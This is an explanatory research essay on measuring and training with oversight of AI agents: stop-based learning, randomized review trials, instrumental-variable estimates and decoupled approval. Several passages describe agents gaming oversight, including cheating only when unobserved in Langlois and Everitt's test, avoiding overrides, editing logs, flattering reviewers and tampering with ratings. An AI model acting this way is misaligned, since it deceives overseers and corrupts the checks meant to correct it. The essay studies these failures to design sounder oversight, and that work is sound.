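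Overseers of an AI agent could likewise give suspicious actions a higher, known chance of review. The agent would then regain some influence over which actions are reviewed, because it affects how suspicious they look. The weighted estimate stays correct as long as no action's chance of review falls to zero, but an agent that looks innocent gets fewer reviews.

### Learning from chosen stops

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out what an agent can learn when stops are its only feedback. A supervisor presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong, and the agent loses one point each time. Write φ(s, a) for the chance of a stop when the agent takes action a in state s, and d(s, a) for the share of its time that the agent spends doing so, with later steps counting for less. The agent's rate of stops is then

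Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

This is linear in d, and the achievable values of d form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, so the policies with the fewest stops make up one of its faces. Pronovost and colleagues judge how informative a supervisor is by the largest gap in true reward between two policies on that face. The face contains only one policy if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but a huge number, many of them useless, if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state.

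In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it was hardly ever stopped but also never landed.

If a coin does the stopping, φ is the same number p everywhere. The shares d add up to one, so every policy has a stop rate of exactly p, and the "face" is the whole solid. No supervisor could be less informative. (In a task that can end, a coin at each step does favour one thing, which is finishing sooner, and that is rarely what anyone wanted to teach.)

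Their remedy, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), adds a *prior policy* that already does the task moderately well, usually because it imitates demonstrations. The agent still loses a point for each stop, but it also receives a small penalty for choosing actions differently from the prior policy. Among the policies that avoid stops, this penalty favours those that resemble the prior, and the lander lands successfully. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has no more stops than the prior policy.

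But the prior has to contain information that the stops lack. A prior trained on the stop signal alone succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. The RIFT paper also proves that no rule for picking among stop-avoiding policies is right for every task. If a coin flip replaced the supervisor's judgment, the stop penalty would be the same for every policy, and RIFT would return the prior.

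Groundless stops can also do harm. Pronovost and colleagues added random stops to those of an informative supervisor. RIFT's lander succeeded 99% of the time without the random stops. It still succeeded 92% of the time when a typical successful run had an 80% chance of a groundless stop, but only 61% when that chance was 99%. They attribute this to stops ending the run, which keeps the agent from seeing what would have come next. Missed stops did far less damage. The lander succeeded 95% of the time even when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop.

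All these supervisors were programs, and most compared each action with the best one available. People seem to supervise differently. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The actions at which they took over were hardly worse than the others. They took over when the robot had made little progress for a while, and their corrections were often poor. A person's intervention does carry information, but much of it concerns the robot's recent behaviour, so an algorithm that attributes the intervention to the action under way will often pick the wrong action.

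Teegavarapu and colleagues' method gives the agent a bonus for the steps that a person corrected. It needs a safeguard because ordinary reinforcement learning passes reward back to earlier steps, which here would reinforce whatever made the person intervene.

### When agents learn to avoid intervention

An agent can learn to avoid stops that carry no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but counted each stop as the end of the task in the training calculations. Because a finished task earns no further reward, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by including in the calculations the reward the agent could have expected after the stop.

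Overrides, where the agent selects one action and a supervisor makes it carry out another, raise the same problem. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the agent's reaction depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms score an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but they differ in which next action they use to calculate that value. *Q-learning* uses the best one, while *Sarsa* uses the agent's actual next action. Under overrides, that can mean either the action the policy selected ("virtual" Sarsa) or the one the agent carried out ("empirical" Sarsa).

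Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for the present one. Evolution strategies, which test whole policies and favour those that get the most reward, account for both.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent chooses between a simulated task and the real one. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, cheated everywhere and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and cheat in reality,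 which earned it the full 3 points. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that get caught are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Ignoring overrides can also cause harm. In a second environment, the Q-learning agent left its off switch alone, as people would want. But in a third, it drank whisky that made its later moves erratic, because it ignored this effect as it would any other override.

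Deciding overrides by coin flip prevents only one of the two ways of avoiding them that Langlois and Everitt distinguish. An agent may pick an action that does not trigger the override, or it may move to a situation where overrides are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch. If every action is equally likely to be overridden, the first is impossible. The second remains open to an agent that can finish in fewer steps or use tools that nobody checks. Training methods for language models mostly reward whole sampled attempts, which probably makes them more like evolution strategies than Q-learning, though Langlois and Everitt did not test these methods.

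### A coin at every eligible step

A random stop lets an experimenter compare what happens with and without an intervention, though it teaches the agent almost nothing. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) make this comparison many times within a single task by adapting the micro-randomized trial, a design from research on health apps.

Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the experiment freezes the proposal, records the history so far and flips a fair coin. On heads, another language model, the reviewer, approves the call, replaces it or suggests a question for the customer. On tails, the call goes ahead. When the task ends, the benchmark's own checks determine the outcome.

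From these data, Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects:

- The *blip with randomized continuation* is the effect on the final outcome of reviewing this proposal, when coins go on deciding about later ones.
- The *blip with no-treatment continuation* is the same effect when no later proposal gets a review.
- The *policy gain* is the effect of following a rule throughout the task, such as "review every order cancellation", compared with never reviewing.

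A hypothetical example shows how these differ. An agent makes two proposals, and reviewing either one would fix the same error. Without review, 60% of tasks succeed, and with one or two reviews, 80% do. Reviewing the first proposal raises the success rate by 20 percentage points if the second is never reviewed. If a coin flip decides whether the second is reviewed, reviewing the first adds only 10 points, because half of the tasks that miss the first review still get the second. Always reviewing both adds 20 points over never reviewing, but adding up the effects of each review without the other would give 40.

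The estimates depend on four assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded run is the one that would have followed from the coin flips that occurred. *Sequential exchangeability* means that, given the history so far, each flip is independent of how the task would turn out under either result. *Positivity* means that every assignment a rule requires had some chance of occurring. *No interference across trajectories* means that a flip in one task does not affect another task.

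Assigning reviews by a fair coin ensures exchangeability and positivity. Because every assigned review takes place, the intention-to-treat effect is the effect of review, and the design does not need the exclusion restriction.

For the first blip, these assumptions are enough. Sawarni and colleagues train a model to predict the outcome with and without review, then correct its predictions using the known chance of review, e. If A is 1 for a reviewed proposal and 0 otherwise, Y is the outcome and m is the prediction, each proposal contributes

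m(1) − m(0) + (A / e) × (Y − m(1)) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) × (Y − m(0)).

Suppose the model predicts 70% success with review and 60% without, but the true rates are 80% and 60%. The predicted effect is 0.10. For reviewed proposals, the average prediction error is also 0.10. Dividing it by the review probability, e = ½, gives 0.20, and adding the predicted effect gives an average contribution of 0.30. Unreviewed proposals have no average error, so they contribute 0.10. Half of the proposals are reviewed, so the overall average is 0.20, which is the true effect. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but can't bias it, because the experimenters know e exactly.

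Estimating the other two effects requires a further model, because few recorded tasks follow the rule of interest. For example, after ten fair coin flips, only one task in 1,024 has had no review. Sawarni and colleagues use a *structural nested mean model*, which assumes that the effect of a review follows a set formula in some recorded features, such as the tool proposed and whether an earlier call failed. They can then use that formula to subtract the effects of later reviews. If the formula is wrong, the estimates may be wrong and their confidence intervals may miss the true values, even if the coin was fair.

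Their largest test of the formula used τ-bench Retail, where agents help simulated customers with orders. They collected 2,280 randomized trajectories (complete task runs) from an agent built on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Review raised the success rate for both lookup calls and calls that change the database. For individual tools, the 95% intervals for the effect of review were above zero for order cancellations and item changes but included zero for payment changes.

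They then tried nine review rules directly, with 456 new runs for each. Both the direct results and the formula's estimates were positive for all nine, and the direct result fell inside the formula's interval for eight. This supports the formula on this benchmark, although the comparison could not detect an error much smaller than the intervals.

On ToolSandbox, a benchmark set in a simulated phone, the outcome is a score that allows partial credit. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to the time and calculation tools, while later reviews remained random, raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Averaging over a whole capability can therefore obscure a benefit that is concentrated in one tool.

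A positive result for one group of calls can also be a fluke. Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups and did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect in any group, we would expect about one of the 49 intervals to lie wholly above zero. The researchers recommend using such results to choose targets, then testing those targets in separate trials with the comparisons fixed in advance.

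The same design can measure harm. In ImpossibleBench, some coding problems come with contradictory tests. A coin flip determined whether an agent built on Qwen3.5 Flash received a neutral note or one urging it to break the rules by editing the tests. After the first failed attempt, the note urging edits raised detected violations by 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth, with one attempt left, it raised them by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9).

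Sawarni and colleagues note that their models were small and that the benchmarks may be too easy for frontier models. They also chose the recorded features by hand and randomized interventions only at fixed points, such as tool calls. The best moment to intervene may depend on what the agent is saying, for example when it contradicts itself or becomes persuasive. Intervening at such moments would first require building a reliable detector for them.

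The experiments estimate how much a review helps, not how good the action was. A review adds nothing to a correct booking or to a false confirmation that fools the reviewer, so a developer who penalized an agent wherever review had a large effect would favour both.

### A policy in training

Sawarni and colleagues never updated their agents, so a coin flip in one task could not affect the next. Training is meant to change how the agent handles later tasks based on the results of earlier ones, so it removes that protection.

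Companies that run recommendation systems have met this problem in their *A/B tests*, which assign users at random to one of two versions of a product. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, describes the loop as

M(t) = F(M(t − 1), D(t − 1)),

where M is the model, D the data that users produced in a given round, and F the training algorithm. Both groups of users add to D, and the model trained on D then serves both. One group's assignment thus affects the other group's later outcomes, which violates the assumption behind potential outcomes that treating one case leaves the others alone.

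Within a round, the coin still works. The model is fixed at that point, so comparing reviewed with unreviewed tasks gives an unbiased effect of review on that version of the agent. It does not give the effect of training with review instead of without it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Take an agent for which review at first adds ten points, and two invented ways its training might go:

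| Stage | Success with review | Success without review | Measured effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 72% | 10 points |
| After training, if the agent learns from corrections | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| After training, if the agent comes to rely on the reviewer | 82% | 65% | 17 points |

Every figure in the last column is correct for the agent at that stage. But review appears to add almost nothing after it has taught the agent to do the work, and to help most after it has made the agent worse at working without review.

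The estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. A greedy algorithm always takes the option with the best average payoff so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns from that exploration, and its expected losses stay below a constant. A randomized comparison on shared data then ranks the greedy algorithm first, although it would do far worse on its own. Unreviewed tasks could have a similar advantage, since they benefit from lessons learned in reviewed tasks without the delay or expense of review.

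*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines this bias as the effect measured in a partial rollout minus the effect of full deployment once everything has adjusted. At the gaming company Roblox, where Zheng and Zhao work, a new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests before launch but had a positive effect afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their images to suit it. The paper gives no figures for this example, so the size of the bias is unclear.

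The direct solution is to train separate agents with and without review and compare them. Zheng and Zhao suggest the equivalent for recommendation systems but warn that it can be prohibitively expensive. The coin flip would then assign each whole training run to review or no review, so a developer who can afford two runs has a sample of two. Li and colleagues offer a cheaper check for their own setting. If performance across all users falls as more of them get the apparently better algorithm, the comparison probably has the wrong sign.

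A developer can also freeze the agent, estimate the effect of review on that version, update the agent, and randomize review again for the next version. This is reasonably safe when the updates are small, and much of reinforcement learning already uses the current version's results in this way. Continuing to reward the agent based on an effect estimated on an earlier version is dangerous, because the agent may since have learned behavior that is absent from the earlier data.

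## The exclusion restriction and the ways an agent can break it

Freezing the agent keeps a coin flip in one task from affecting the next task. Within a task, the flip may still affect the outcome in several ways. This is fine if the company only wants the total effect of selecting a task for review. But the Wald ratio recovers the effect of review only under the exclusion restriction, which requires that the flip affect the outcome solely through review.

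The formal statement needs four potential outcomes per task. Y(z, d) is the outcome if the draw comes up z (1 for selected, 0 for not) and the review status is d (1 for reviewed, 0 for not). Exclusion requires that

Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for d = 0 and d = 1, for every task.

Random assignment is a separate condition from exclusion. It requires the coin flip to be independent of all four outcomes and of whether the task would be reviewed under either result. Exclusion can fail even when the coin is fair. For example, if an agent checks the dates twice when it sees heads, an unreviewed booking may succeed on heads but fail on tails, so that Y(1, 0) = 1 and Y(0, 0) = 0.

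Imbens calls exclusion the most critical assumption behind instrumental variables, and typically the most controversial. An instrument such as the draft lottery gives people a reason to take the treatment, but it may also give them a reason to do other things that affect the outcome. Imbens says the design of an experiment secures exclusion only in double-blind, single-dose placebo trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who got the real drug, and overseeing an AI agent is rarely much like such a trial.

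### How a small direct effect becomes a large error

Suppose that review adds b to every task's chance of success, and that selection adds a further g whether or not a review follows. Then

Y = c + bD + gZ,

where c covers everything else about the task. Random assignment makes c equal on average in the two halves. If π is the first stage, the gap in success between the halves is bπ + g, and dividing by π gives

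Wald ratio = b + g / π.

Suppose overseers review 15% of selected tasks and 5% of the others, so π = 0.1. Review has no effect on success (b = 0), but an agent that learns of its selection takes slightly more care, which raises success from 70% to 72%. The ratio is then 0.02 / 0.1, and the company concludes that review raises success by 20 percentage points. With 100,000 tasks in each half, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 to 24 points, and more data would narrow it around 20 even though the true effect is zero.

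The formula also shows how large a direct effect would have to be to produce the whole estimate. In the first worked example, a gap of 7 points and a first stage of 0.70 gave an estimate of 10 points, so it would take a direct effect of 7 points. With a first stage of 0.1, the same estimate would come from a gap of 1 point, and a direct effect of 1 point could produce all of it.

In most applications, nobody is trying to produce a direct effect. The physicians who got letters about influenza, for example, had no stake in the estimate. But if a developer used the ratio as an agent's reward, training would favour any behaviour that produced a direct effect. With a first stage of 0.1, each point of direct effect would add ten points to the reward, while each point of the treatment's real effect would add only one.

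The derivation assumed the same effects in every task. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, worked out the error when effects vary. As Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023), in *Canonical Research Designs IV*, presents their result,

Wald ratio = average effect among compliers + H × P(non-complier) / P(complier),

provided that no task gets the opposite of its assignment. H is the average effect of the draw on non-compliers, the tasks whose review status is the same whichever way the coin lands. Since the draw does not change whether these tasks get a review, any effect it has on them must be direct.

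With a first stage of 0.70, non-compliers make up 30% of tasks, and a direct effect of 2 points among them adds 2 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.9 points. With a first stage of 0.1 they make up 90%, and the same effect adds 18 points. (The other 2 points of the 20-point error come from compliers. If selection affects them directly as well, the first term is the combined effect of selection and review. A company that always announces its reviews might want exactly that number.)

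Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses a series of simple examples to argue that exclusion is likely to fail among non-compliers, the people who would take the treatment, or refuse it, whatever the instrument's value. In the booking company, overseers run out of time in the afternoon and skip some selected tasks. If the agent learned of its selection in the morning, it has already taken extra care over those tasks, and the ratio includes the improvement in the effect of review even though the tasks were never reviewed. The company could avoid this by telling the agent only when a review starts. Any extra care the agent then took would be part of the effect of review.

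### What the data can reveal

A violation sometimes shows up in the data. Imbens notes that when the outcome is either success or failure, the intention-to-treat effect can't be larger than the first stage, because the draw should change only compliers' outcomes, and each of those by at most one. The invented example passes this test, with an intention-to-treat effect of 2 points and a first stage of 10, even though its estimate is entirely wrong.

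Sharper tests look at particular groups. In the influenza experiment, patients who got the vaccine without a letter would have had it anyway. With the letter, the vaccinated group should include the same kind of people plus the compliers. The share of patients who both got the vaccine and went to hospital should therefore be at least as high with the letter as without it. In Imbens's counts, the share was 2.11% with the letter (31 of 1,472 patients) and 2.16% without it (30 of 1,389), a violation so small that chance could easily explain it. Imbens adds that no test is sure to detect every violation, however large the sample.

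Another check is to look at cases where the instrument should have no effect. Researchers studying violent conflict have used rainfall as an instrument for farm income, assuming that rain affects conflict only through income. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites Sarsons (2015), who found similar levels of conflict in places where dams protected incomes from the weather. Rain is plausibly random there, but it seems to affect conflict in other ways too.

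A company could create such a group on purpose. It would select tasks at random and notify the agent as usual, but review none of the tasks in the group, whether selected or not. Any gap between selected and unselected tasks in this group would be a direct effect of selection. The agent must not be able to tell these tasks from others, and the company should run the check on a frozen copy of the agent, since one that was still training might learn to ignore the notices.

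### Four ways around the treatment

Whether an effect of the draw counts as direct depends on the company's choice of treatment and outcome. In the simplest case, the agent notices that it was selected and changes how it works. Even without an explicit notice, a slower tool or an extra logging message could reveal the selection to models that already recognize many tests.

An agent that talks its reviewer into approving a bad booking doesn't break the exclusion restriction if the treatment is review and the outcome comes from the airline's records. The persuasion is part of the review, so the ratio correctly measures how little such reviews achieve.

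Now suppose the company wants to know how much careful work raises approval, to set rewards. The treatment is whether the agent double-checks a booking, and the outcome is the overseer's approval. Overseers grade every conversation, but the company warns the agent about the grading in a random half of them. The warning leads the agent to double-check an extra 10% of bookings and to write more reassuring summaries. If the summaries raise approval by 2 points and double-checking has no effect, the ratio of 2 points to 10% still gives an estimated effect of 20 points for double-checking.

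An agent with access to the logs can break the exclusion restriction without affecting the booking or the reviewer's judgment. If it changes one failure to a success in every fifty selected tasks, the recorded success rate for those tasks rises by 2 percentage points.

The interruption can also break exclusion when the agent is honest. Suppose the treatment is a correction by an overseer, which happens in 10% of selected bookings and no others, and raises the success rate of the corrected bookings by 40 points. To make corrections possible, the company pauses every selected booking, and in 3% of them the fare expires during the pause and the booking fails. Corrections raise the selected half's success rate by 4 points and expired fares lower it by 3, so the gap between the halves is 1 point. Dividing that gap by the 10% correction rate gives an estimated effect of 10 points instead of 40.

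Hiding the draw from the agent (blinding), reviewing later and keeping isolated records each help with some of these problems.

| Route | Hiding the draw from the agent | Drawing and reviewing after the task | Copying records before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent notices its selection | Closes it | Closes it | No help |
| The agent persuades the reviewer | Makes persuasion equal in both halves, but does not stop it | Prevents live argument, but not persuasive text in the record | Helps if the record settles the question without the agent's account |
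| The agent alters the record | Makes alterations equal in both halves, but does not stop them | Gives the agent longer to make them | Closes it, if the agent cannot change the copies or what went into them |
| The interruption changes the task | No help | Closes it | No help |

Blinding protects the comparison between the two halves, but it does not correct the verdicts. If an agent edits every log, both halves look perfect and the estimated effect of review is zero.

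A review that starts after a task has ended cannot change its outcome, so there is no effect to estimate, and the random draw only decides which tasks are reviewed. A company that wants overseers to correct bookings therefore has to let them interrupt the agent before it finishes. The company could then pause the unselected bookings for just as long without reviewing them, as a placebo, so that fares would expire equally often in both groups.

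A perfectly hidden draw also cannot change how the agent works, so it can serve as an instrument for the overseer's actions but not for the agent's own behaviour. To learn the effects of the agent's behaviour, the developer needs an instrument that the agent can detect and respond to.

### Gaming as a source of information

The university in the work of Harris and colleagues uses an instrument of that kind, because applicants know the admissions formula and respond to it. The model is easiest to follow with one measured attribute, such as high-school grades. An applicant starts from a baseline b and can put in effort a, which raises the attribute at a personal rate e:

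x = b + e × a.

The university predicts college performance using a published weight θ on x. The applicant wants a high prediction, but effort has a cost of a² / 2. Maximizing θx − a² / 2 gives a = eθ, so the attribute the university sees is

x = b + e²θ.

The applicant's later college grade is y = θ\*x + o, where θ\* is the true effect the university wants to know and o is everything else that affects the grade. Family background influences b, e and o, so an ordinary regression of y on x gives a biased estimate of θ\*.

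Substituting for x gives

y = θ\*e²θ + (θ\*b + o).

The two-stage estimate comes from regressing x and y separately on the published weight θ. The slope for x estimates the average of e², and the slope for y estimates θ\* times that average, so dividing the second slope by the first gives an estimate of θ\*. If a one-unit increase in the weight raises high-school grades by 0.4 and college grades by 0.2, the estimate is 0.5. This is the Wald ratio again, for an instrument that takes many values. It works because the university sets θ without regard to who is applying, and because θ affects y only through x.

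With several attributes, the university has to vary each weight independently. Harris and colleagues prove an error bound that halves if the variance of the weights doubles, or if four times as many people apply. They acknowledge that random formulas may seem unfair to applicants and suggest small variations around a reasonable rule.

In their simulation of 5,000 applicants, ordinary regression gave a false SAT effect of about 0.05 points of college grade average per 100 SAT points, and more data did not remove it. The error of the two-stage estimate kept shrinking with more data, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of applicants.

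### When agents can change what nobody measures

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) models people who can also change hidden attributes. In its example, a car insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Holding the licence lowers accident costs by one unit, as does each unit of defensive driving. Owning a car doesn't affect those costs by itself.

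If the insurer rewards car ownership, customers buy cars and then drive more defensively to protect their investment. If it rewards motorcycle licences, customers learn to ride, and the experience makes them more reckless. Applying the two-stage method to the numbers that Shavit and colleagues give for these actions produces the following:

| Rewarded attribute | Change in the attribute | Change in defensive driving | Accident costs saved | Instrumental estimate | True effect |
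|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +1 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first estimate invents an effect, and the second has the wrong sign. If h is the hidden attribute and β\* its true effect, the estimate is

θ\* + β\* × (change in h) / (change in x),

which has the same form as b + g / π. The change in defensive driving provides the direct effect, and the change in the measured attribute is the first stage.

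More data would not separate the two effects. Harris and colleagues give an extreme case in which the hidden attribute always equals the measured one. The outcomes are then the same whether each attribute has an effect of 1 or the measured one has an effect of 2 and the hidden one has none.

Shavit and colleagues can recover the true effects only when every relevant attribute is visible, but they can find the rule that leads to the best outcomes even when some are hidden. The insurer first publishes no rule, then rewards one visible attribute at a time, and records the average outcome each time. In the example, rewarding car ownership saves 2, rewarding minivans saves nothing and rewarding motorcycle licences costs 1. The best linear rule therefore rewards car ownership and penalizes motorcycle licences, even though a licence by itself lowers costs.

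This procedure measures the effect of each rule, like an intention-to-treat analysis, so it needs no exclusion restriction. A developer could compare oversight rules in the same way and keep the one with the best results, without knowing how it works. The developer would still need an outcome measure that the agent cannot corrupt. Shavit and colleagues also assume that new people arrive in every round, whereas an agent may carry what it learned under one rule into the next. They say that subjects who persist from round to round may need different techniques.

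### Which model fits an AI agent

Which model fits better depends partly on the outcome. Suppose the booking assistant can reach the airline only through a tool that logs every call. If the outcome is whether the airline issued the right ticket, the assistant can affect it only through those calls, and the model of Harris and colleagues may be a fair approximation. If the outcome is the user's rating, the assistant can also raise it with tone, flattery or a false confirmation, and Shavit's model fits much better.

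Even if the developer logs every word the assistant writes, the regression uses only a few numbers computed from the log, so an attribute such as reassurance remains hidden if nobody measured it. The developer could add more measurements, but each one needs its own independently varied weight, and no list of measurements is likely to be complete for an agent that writes long messages and code.

Training makes this problem worse even if the agent does not intend to deceive, because it adjusts parameters that the agent uses for many kinds of behaviour. A reward for double-checking may also change how the agent describes its mistakes. Harris and colleagues also assume that subjects know the current rule in full and respond to it rationally. An agent could learn the rule from its instructions. Otherwise, the developer would have to train a separate copy under each rule, and the sample would be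 only a handful of training runs.

Shavit's model therefore remains the better fit for a capable agent whose reward depends on human judgment. The main exceptions are narrow systems that affect the outcome only through a few recorded quantities.

Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, extended the instrumental approach to decisions over many steps. In one of their examples, a company recommends a product to each new customer, who may buy something else for private reasons. The company sees its own situation s (such as its stock), its recommendation a, the purchase o and its revenue r. It wants to learn the function R that links revenue to the first three. Private preferences influence both the purchase and the revenue, so an ordinary regression is biased. But if those preferences are independent of s and a, the correct function satisfies

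E[r − R(s, a, o) | s, a] = 0.

Its errors may be related to what the customer bought, but they average to zero for each combination of situation and recommendation. The situation and the recommendation together serve as the instrument. Yu and colleagues prove that, given enough relevant data, the gap between the policy they learn from past records and the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records.

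Their assumptions suit a stream of customers better than one AI agent working through a long task. Each customer cares only about the immediate reward, while an agent trained on the result of a whole task may accept a loss now to look trustworthy later. The private characteristics must also be independent from step to step. Yu and colleagues allow for a single subject if each step tests a different trait, such as leadership in one job interview and technical skill in the next, but an agent's tendency to hide errors would presumably persist through the whole task. Finally, the subject's private actions must affect revenue only through what the company observes, which raises the exclusion problem again.

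### Instruments for learned reward models

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes instrumental variables as a direct remedy for reward hacking. The remedy applies to the *reward model*, a program that learns from people's preferences to score responses. These scores serve as the reward in training. Reward models often favour surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, so the model in training learns to produce them.

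Fokoué's remedy requires an instrument Z that affects true preference Y only through response quality D, not through the response's surface features. The estimate is the covariance of Z and Y divided by the covariance of Z and D, which equals the Wald ratio when Z has two values. Fokoué's example is "randomly assigned response templates that constrain format independently of content."

The template example does not meet the conditions. A template changes the format, and the instrument must not affect ratings through surface features such as format. If people rate bullet points more highly, a template with bullet points raises ratings directly. And if the template leaves the content alone, it does not change the quality of the response, so the first stage is zero and the ratio is undefined.

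A template might also change content slightly, for instance if a list prompts the model to include an option it would have left out. The bias would then be largest, because the formula divides the template's direct effect on approval by the share of responses it improves. If the template improves 4% of responses and its appearance alone raises approval by 2 points, the estimated effect of quality is 50 points too high.

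The choice of Y causes another difficulty. A developer who could observe true preference would not need a reward model. If Y is ratings instead, the formula estimates the effect of quality on ratings, including the raters' errors. Instrumental variables correct for hidden common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but in Fokoué's causal diagram, surface features lie on the path from the response to the reward model's score. They distort the measurement itself, which an instrument does not correct.

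A better instrument would change the quality of a response without changing how it looks. A developer might give the model a useful reference document for a random half of questions, then have a separate program rewrite every answer in the same style and length. This could still fail, because the document may help the model sound authoritative as well as answer correctly, and a model trained to please raters has an incentive to sound authoritative.

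Random templates are more useful as a treatment in their own right. The developer can present the same content in two formats, chosen by coin flip, and measure how much the format alone raises the score. This comparison needs no exclusion restriction, and it identifies a specific bias that the developer can train out of the reward model. The comparison covers only features that someone has thought to vary, and a model in training may find others that raise its score.

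## Rating an action chosen independently of the one taken

Reviewing actions at random doesn't change how they rank, but drawing a second action at random can. The agent draws two actions from its policy and carries out one, and a person rates the other. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) named this method *decoupled approval* in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. If the agent tampers with the rating, it raises the score of whichever action the person is rating, so tampering isn't favored over other actions.

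### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Standard reinforcement learning models a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. It assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop that assumption in what they call a *corrupt-feedback* decision process. At each step, in state s, the agent takes an action a and also sends a question k to whoever provides the feedback. The true answer is δ(s, k). The action leads to a new state s′, which may alter the answer on its way back, so the agent receives

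c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where c is the *corruption function*. The true reward remains in the model as a way to evaluate the finished agent, but the agent doesn't learn from it.

Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It could get the user hooked on games, making the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so earn higher ratings. The corruption is the difference between the preferences the user now reports and the ones the user would have had without the manipulation.

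In decoupled approval, the question k is a possible action, and δ(s, k) is the person's *approval* of taking it in state s. Approval covers the action's long-term consequences as well as its immediate result, so the agent can learn *myopically*, which means training maximizes approval of the present action and ignores all later ratings.

### Why the corruption cancels

The simplest version uses policy gradients, a family of methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions. Each step of training goes as follows:

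1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π, and independently draws a second action k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, which leads to the state s′.
4. It receives the recorded rating of k, which a may have corrupted.
5. Training changes the probability of k according to that rating, and makes no use of a.

If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary training on approval.

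Write d for the recorded rating and ∇log π(k) for the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the log-probability of k. The update is proportional to d × ∇log π(k). Now assume that tampering adds an amount c(s′), which depends on the new state but not on the question. The average update is then

E[d × ∇log π(k)]

= E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇log π(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c(s′) × ∇log π(k)]

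= E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k)].

The second line substitutes the assumption about tampering, and the third splits the sum. The fourth uses the independent draws. The new state depends on a, and k has nothing to do with a, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The last line holds because E[∇log π(k)] is zero:

Σ π(k) × ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

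Probabilities add up to one, so no change to the policy can make every action more likely. A bonus given equally to all questions therefore does not change the policy on average.

The remaining term is the average update the agent would have received if nobody could corrupt the ratings. The developer doesn't need to detect the tampering or know its size. In ordinary approval training, the fourth line fails because the action that changed the state is also the one being rated.

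### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either work honestly, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper, which earns 0 but adds 5 to whatever rating the system records at that step. Ordinary training records 1 for honest work and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so it favours tampering.

With decoupling, there are four possible ratings:

| Action taken | Recorded rating of honest work | Recorded rating of tampering |
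|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |

Honest work is rated 1 higher than tampering in both rows. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 5p for honest work and 5p for tampering, so the difference is 1 for any p. Ordinary training uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it compares a rating of 1 for honest work with 5 for tampering.

The cancellation holds only on average. A step in the bottom-right cell still pushes the policy strongly towards tampering, and other steps have to offset that push. If tampering added 500 instead of 5, honest work would still lead by 1 on average, but the noise from tampering would be 100 times as large. The agent would need roughly 10,000 times as many ratings to detect that lead equally reliably.

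Now suppose that tampering adds 5 only to ratings of tampering. The bottom-left cell becomes 1, so honest work averages 1 and tampering averages 5p. Tampering has the higher average once p exceeds 0.2. If an agent begins by tampering 10% of the time, tampering averages 0.5 and honest work averages 1, so the agent learns to stop tampering. If it begins at 30%, tampering averages 1.5, so the agent learns to tamper more, which widens the gap.

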